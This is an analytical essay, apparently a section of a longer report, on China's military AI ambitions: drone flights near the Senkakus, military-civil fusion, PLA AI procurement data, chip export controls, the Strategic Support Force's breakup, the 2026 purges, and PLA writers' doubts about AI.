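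Using so many organizations makes command difficult, because the navy, the coast guard, the police and local governments have separate chains of authority, and the militia is hard to organize as a single body. Yatsuzuka's 2019 commentary covers a June 2018 article in which Huang Zicai and two other officers at the PLA's academy for border and coastal defense proposed a solution. They wanted AI to support a "five in one" system linking the party, the government, the military, the police and civilians. Unmanned craft would take over much of the routine work of asserting claims, and AI would help the authorities respond accurately to sudden incidents. The officers expected this to need fewer people, reduce public pressure at home and abroad, and let China control how a dispute developed.

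A shared computer system could give a coast guard captain and a naval officer the same information. It would help less if they received conflicting orders, because someone would still have to decide which order took precedence.

Yatsuzuka suggested that two drone flights near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, "may be the intelligent warfare on the horizon". In May 2017 a small Chinese drone flew over the islands' territorial waters. In April 2018 what appeared to be a Chinese reconnaissance drone spent several hours north of the islands in Japan's air defense identification zone, an area extending beyond national airspace where Japan monitors approaching aircraft. Japan sent up fighters both times. His suggestion goes too far, because a person can fly a drone by remote control without any AI, and Yatsuzuka himself treats AI control as a further step.

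The flights have since become much more common. The Japan Times (2025) reported that Japan detected 30 Chinese drones in fiscal 2024, which ended in March 2025, more than the 26 it had detected in the previous eleven fiscal years combined. A defense ministry official thought China might have moved from trial flights to regular operations. According to The Diplomat (2025), Japan detected four in fiscal 2021, and the 30 include some that it only presumed to be Chinese. Seventeen of the 30 passed between Taiwan and Yonaguni, Japan's westernmost island, on their way to the Pacific and back.

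The increase continued into 2025. Japan's Ministry of Defense (2025) reported more drone flights between Yonaguni and Taiwan in April–September than in the same months of 2024. The ministry's *Annual Report on JASDF fighters scramble (FY2025)* (2026) gives no separate total for drones, but it shows that scrambles against all Chinese aircraft fell from 464 in fiscal 2024 to 366 in fiscal 2025. They rose to 139 in April–June 2026, from 122 a year earlier, and the ministry's provisional total for April–July was 190. Drones are a small part of this traffic. Even if each of the 30 drones in fiscal 2024 had caused a separate scramble, they would have accounted for only about 6 percent of scrambles against Chinese aircraft.

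Yatsuzuka treats the growth in China's drone flights as one sign that military intelligentization is speeding up, but the flight figures do not measure how autonomous the aircraft are.

He also expects the flights to make a crisis more likely. A Japanese pilot who meets a drone cannot signal to a pilot on board, and Japan has to send up a crewed fighter each time while China risks only a drone. In 2025 he added that the flights increase tension and distrust at the scene. He thinks replacing the remote pilot with AI would further complicate the political and legal questions. The border-defense officers, by contrast, expected AI to make incidents easier to handle.

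Unmanned aircraft could also calm a crisis, since a government can more easily overlook the loss of a drone than the death of a pilot. But it might also take more risks for the same reason. Zhao Xiangang and Liu Xiaoxing similarly warned in the PLA Daily in 2019 that lower casualties could make leaders more willing to go to war.

So far, crewed aircraft have caused at least as much alarm as uncrewed ones. In December 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense, J-15 fighters from a Chinese aircraft carrier repeatedly directed their radar at Japanese F-15s, which a pilot may take as preparation to fire. Japan could at least assume that a pilot had chosen to do it. After a collision with an autonomous drone, Japan would have to work out whether anyone had ordered the maneuver, and China might not know either.

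## Whether the PLA can carry it out

In his 2019 NIDS commentary, Yatsuzuka wrote that Chinese military reform and technology had advanced on a scale that "largely exceeded Japan's expectations". He still thought the party's road map would be difficult to carry out. Intelligentized warfare depends on the science and technology of the whole country, and China's pursuit of advanced technology had already caused friction with the West. He warned that lasting friction could shake China's economic growth. By January 2025 he also had doubts about how the PLA was organizing the work.

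### Military-civil fusion

In the 2021 NIDS report, Yatsuzuka and Iwamoto describe military-civil fusion as a two-way flow. The military passes production work and research results to civilian firms, and civilian firms, universities and institutes develop and make equipment for the military. For AI, the flow toward the military matters more, because private companies develop many of the technologies the PLA wants.

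The PLA has been involved in the civilian economy since before the People's Republic was founded. In the 1980s the government cut military spending and encouraged units to run hotels and other businesses, which led to widespread fraud. Hu Jintao's government began to promote "military-civil fusion" in December 2005, and Xi made it a national strategy in March 2015. Yatsuzuka and Iwamoto think money was part of the reason, since economic growth was slowing and outsourcing expensive work might let the PLA modernize without straining the budget.

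In January 2017 the party set up a Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development, chaired by Xi. A department of the industry ministry had previously handled coordination, but it had too little authority over the military. The government also made it easier for private firms to do defense work, which had required up to four permits. Reforms in 2015 and 2017 simplified the permits and opened more sensitive equipment to private companies. By March 2016 more than 1,000 private companies held a certificate to research and produce weapons, 127 percent more than at the end of 2010.

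Official figures can make the policy look more successful than it is. A party secretary at the Dalian shipyard said that 412 of the 532 organizations that worked on the aircraft carrier *Shandong*, or 77 percent, came from the civil sector. But he counted state-owned enterprises and research institutes among the 412, so the figure doesn't show how much private firms contributed.

Chinese specialists have complained about how the policy works in practice. Jiang Luming, of the PLA's National Defense University, said the military and local governments each acted within their own systems. The law guaranteed defense contractors a profit in proportion to their costs, which gave them little reason to economize. In March 2020 the PLA's procurement website listed 30 regional telephone numbers for companies with questions, but only 15 of the lines were fully open.

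In the report's conclusions, Yatsuzuka writes that the PLA fears depending on American and other foreign companies for core technologies, so the government wants to make them at home quickly. But he says China still needs exchanges with Western countries to obtain some of those technologies and the people who understand them. A case he and Iwamoto cite shows how these aims conflict. In 2008 a Chinese railway equipment company acquired Dynex, a British maker of power semiconductors, and the technology reportedly helped the Chinese navy develop an electromagnetic catapult for launching aircraft from carriers. Cases like this led Western governments to tighten their rules on Chinese investment, which made further acquisitions harder.

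The dilemma is a stronger argument than Yatsuzuka's 2019 warning about growth, because export controls can deprive the PLA of a particular chip or specialist even if the Chinese economy keeps growing.

### Research and trained people

By January 2025, Yatsuzuka thought Chinese academic research on AI had reached the American level. He cites an Australian Strategic Policy Institute comparison of ten fields in AI, computing and communications, based on the most-cited 10 percent of papers from 2018 to 2022. China led in seven and the United States in three. He notes that a highly cited paper is not evidence of military use.

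China was less successful at keeping its researchers. According to figures Yatsuzuka takes from MacroPolo, an American think tank, China produced nearly half of the world's top AI talent at undergraduate level, but nearly half of those people went abroad for graduate school. Nearly half of the Chinese students who earned doctorates abroad then found work there. The 2021 report put the share of Chinese who stayed long term after earning doctorates in the United States at nearly 90 percent. That figure was not limited to AI, so the lower MacroPolo figure is not evidence that more people were going home.

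MacroPolo's own surveys are better evidence of a change. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of top AI researchers who came from China rose, and the share who worked there rose rapidly. Yatsuzuka notes that those in China mostly joined universities and institutes, whereas companies were the main employers in the United States. He suggests that the party's suspicion of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, may have made private AI firms a risky place to work.

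This might hold back Chinese companies, but it is less of a problem for the PLA, which also buys from universities. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, counted 114 AI-related military contracts won in 2023–24 by the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to the defense sector. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won another 92.

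### What the PLA buys

Yatsuzuka's contract figures come from *Harnessed Lightning*, which Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy wrote in 2021 for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They collected more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defense companies published in 2020, and examined 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. About 1.9 percent of the public contracts awarded between April and November concerned AI or autonomy. The 343 contracts are only about 0.5 percent of the 66,000 records, so the 1.9 percent figure must refer to a smaller set. The buyers wanted AI mainly for analyzing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need repair, conducting information warfare, and helping unmanned vehicles navigate and recognize targets.

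Private companies made up 60 percent of the suppliers and state defense companies 24.5 percent. No supplier won more than four contracts. Yatsuzuka thought this might show that military-civil fusion was bringing new firms into defense work. The largest buyers were the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), with 82 contracts, and the Strategic Support Force, with 65. He inferred from this that military use of AI was furthest along in space, cyber and information operations.

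The inference about space is shaky, because CASC also makes missiles and drones. Its purchases could have been for any of these.

McFaul and colleagues studied 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, concentrating on the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts. Companies that reported no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than state-owned enterprises or research institutions. But state-owned enterprises won larger contracts, worth more than four times as much on average. Among contracts with published values, they won $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for companies that reported no state ownership. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether military-civil fusion was responsible for the number of newer firms among the suppliers.

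The 2020 data are also dated. One of the two largest buyers, the Strategic Support Force, no longer exists, and the contracts predate the spread of large language models. By 2023, PLA Daily writers were discussing ChatGPT as an aid to analysis and planning, and the newer data include a speech-processing and translation system from iFlytek Digital. The two sets of contracts can't be combined to show a trend, because the earlier set includes purchases by state companies and the later one covers only notices from the PLA.

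Purchases grew within the newer data. The number of notices rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024 (the study gives 16 percent, which doesn't match its own counts). Their value rose 12.5 percent. Neither study covers secret contracts, which may well include the most important weapons.

### From orders to equipment in service

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of the PLA's requests for bids from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted AI for every domain. Its requests included programs that combine data from many sources and programs that help commanders decide, from strategy down to the choice of targets. These requests fit what Chinese theorists had written about speed of decision, but they don't show that the PLA has working systems.

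Many of the contract awards that McFaul and colleagues describe are for development, testing or training. One CASC subsidiary won a contract for a simulator of a drone's ground controls, and Harbin Engineering University won one for a model to help swarms of underwater drones reorganize during a mission. An army needs such work before it can use autonomous weapons widely, so the contracts show a serious effort that was still partly preparatory.

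At a parade in September 2025, the PLA displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade showed that the machines exist, but not how many units have them. The reconnaissance drones that Japan tracks are clearly in service, whatever their degree of autonomy.

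### Chips and foreign suppliers

For AI, the dilemma over foreign technology matters most in chips. Under its industrial plan Made in China 2025, the government aimed to make 70 percent of essential parts and key materials at home by 2025. That target covered manufacturing as a whole, so meeting it would not have guaranteed the PLA a supply of the most advanced processors.

American restrictions initially reached only a small part of the PLA's supply chain. CSET found that 8 percent of the 273 AI suppliers in its 2020 data appeared on US export-control or sanctions lists. Some suppliers made a business of reselling foreign components or data to sanctioned Chinese defense companies and PLA units. Washington has since listed more organizations. In December 2022 it added a Nanjing institute belonging to the state electronics company CETC, saying that the institute helped develop, make and acquire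 AI chips for military modernization. The institute still won five AI-related contracts in 2023–24. Most of the private suppliers and research institutions in the newer data were not under US sanctions.

In April 2026 the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* used PLA procurement documents to argue for tighter limits on China's access to compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI. The Observatory assumes that American chips are still useful to the Chinese military, which supports Yatsuzuka's view that dependence on foreign technology is a weakness.

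The effect of a chip shortage would depend on the task. Training a large model takes many advanced chips, whereas a program that recognizes ships can run on modest hardware inside a drone. CSET expected the PLA to put more AI directly into its weapons so that they could keep working if an enemy cut their links to headquarters. Export controls would probably hinder the ambitious "command brain" that some PLA writers imagine more than they would hinder simple autonomous weapons.

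### The end of the Strategic Support Force

The PLA created the Strategic Support Force in late 2015 to handle space, cyber and electronic warfare. It was also supposed to test new technology and speed up the development of new kinds of combat forces. In 2019 Yatsuzuka considered it the core organization for intelligentized warfare. In April 2024 the government announced that it was splitting the force into three. An Aerospace Force and a Cyberspace Force took over space and cyber operations, and an Information Support Force became responsible for the networks that connect the rest of the PLA.

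Yatsuzuka sees corruption behind the decision. The force's commander, Ju Qiansheng, had disappeared from public view amid reports of an investigation. Yatsuzuka argues that if Ju was corrupt, graft was probably widespread in the force, and intelligentization had probably gone less well than the leadership first hoped. Three days after the announcement, Yatsuzuka had written in The Strategist's *New Chinese reform addresses overlaps, reflects challenge of military control* (2024) that if Ju did not get command of the Cyberspace Force, it would mean there had been massive corruption.

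That test is weak evidence, since a general can lose a post for many reasons. An army can also improve despite corruption, and in the same article Yatsuzuka predicted that the PLA's growth and corruption would both continue. His argument is stronger for AI than for most equipment, though. An inspector can count missiles, but if a bribed official approves software that works only on its demonstration data, nobody may find out until a war.

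Yatsuzuka also worries that no single body is now in charge. He could not identify which of the new forces had taken over testing new technology. If every service develops its own AI, the systems may not work together. For example, a navy program for finding ships might not be able to use pictures from an air force drone, which would undermine the "integrated" war that PLA writers describe.

This risk existed before the break-up of the Strategic Support Force. In the 2020 data, the force accounted for 65 of the 343 AI contracts, or about a fifth, so other organizations were already buying most of the AI. Yatsuzuka's 2019 commentary also noted that the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission was mainly responsible for the strategic management of defense technology. The PLA may therefore still have other means of coordination, although it lost an important center for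 testing.

He also expects the new forces to have less political weight. The head of the Strategic Support Force held the same grade as the heads of the army, navy and air force, while the new commanders are one grade lower, so their forces may get less money. Yatsuzuka gives no budget figures to show this. The lower grade may also matter less than it seems, because the space and cyber organizations had been departments inside the old force. Wuthnow (2025), in *A New Step in China's Military Reform*, points out that the reform put the Information Support Force and three other support forces under Xi's direct control.

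Wuthnow views the reform's purpose more favorably. He thinks Xi wanted the PLA to get better at controlling information and conducting joint operations after seeing Russian troops struggle with both in Ukraine. Yatsuzuka partly agreed in April 2024. He noted that departments of the Strategic Support Force had overlapping duties in space operations and intelligence, and thought removing the duplication would improve the PLA's ability to fight. He does not mention this benefit in his 2025 commentary.

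Both may be right, because running today's networks is a different job from experimenting with new AI. A force that only runs networks could get better at it, although Yatsuzuka doubted that the force's first commander, Bi Yi, a former army training officer, knew the work. The reform may have helped the PLA with informatized warfare while leaving no part of it clearly responsible for intelligentized warfare.

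### The purges of 2026

The case for direct control by Xi depends on the Central Military Commission being able to do its job, which was in question by late 2026. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that on 28 August the government removed Zhang Youxia, the second-in-command, and Liu Zhenli from the state version of the commission. Only two of its seven seats were still filled. Ruberry's *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'* (2026) reports that in September the authorities accused the two men of disloyalty as well as corruption.

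At the end of October the party promoted Zhang Shengmin, the only general left beside Xi at the top of the PLA, to the Politburo. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) notes that he also holds a post overseeing discipline in the military.

Xi has been filling some of the gaps below the commission. New full generals had taken over key commands by August, according to *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA. But many other senior posts appeared to have acting or unconfirmed holders. The Star's *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reports that by November, observers had used insignia and seating at a party meeting to identify new heads of the theater commands, which run joint operations.

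These events confirm Yatsuzuka's 2024 prediction that Xi's distrust of the military would deepen and the investigations would continue. Their effect on AI is harder to judge. Engineers can keep writing software when generals are removed, and honest procurement would help them. But someone senior has to settle disputes between the services and decide how much authority to give machines, and an acting commander who fears investigation may avoid these decisions.

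### Does the PLA expect too much of AI?

Yatsuzuka concluded in 2025 that the military, government and private sector were actively advancing intelligentization, but that it clearly faced problems. CSET had been more impressed in 2021, when it saw "extraordinary progress" in buying AI for combat and support. The two judgements are compatible, since an army can buy a lot of technology without being well organized to use it.

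Yatsuzuka's doubts are mostly about institutions, but Takagi's review of the PLA Daily's theory articles from 2023 found that PLA writers also have technical ones. AI learns best from large amounts of labeled data, but reconnaissance data and intercepted messages arrive unlabeled. Some writers warned that methods that succeed in civilian speech or image recognition would therefore work less well in war. Others pointed out that ChatGPT gives unreliable answers on military subjects missing from its training data. Another objection was that a system able to learn within minutes, fast enough to keep up with a battle, might need quantum computers.

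Takagi concludes that the PLA understands these limits but may still be overestimating AI. He found writers who expected many problems of current warfare to disappear once AI had created a new kind of war, just as cars ended the problem of horse manure in London's streets. He compares this belief with the 1920s theory that bombing alone could win wars, which the Second World War disproved. But he also notes that Germany developed its ideas for fast armored warfare while tanks were still primitive, then used those ideas to defeat France in 1940.

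The officers who warn about bad data may not be the ones who promise a new kind of war, so Takagi may have found two camps rather than one overconfident PLA. His articles also date from 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then, which weakens the objections about what the models can do. Better models do much less to solve the data problem, because the PLA has no recent war of its own to learn from.
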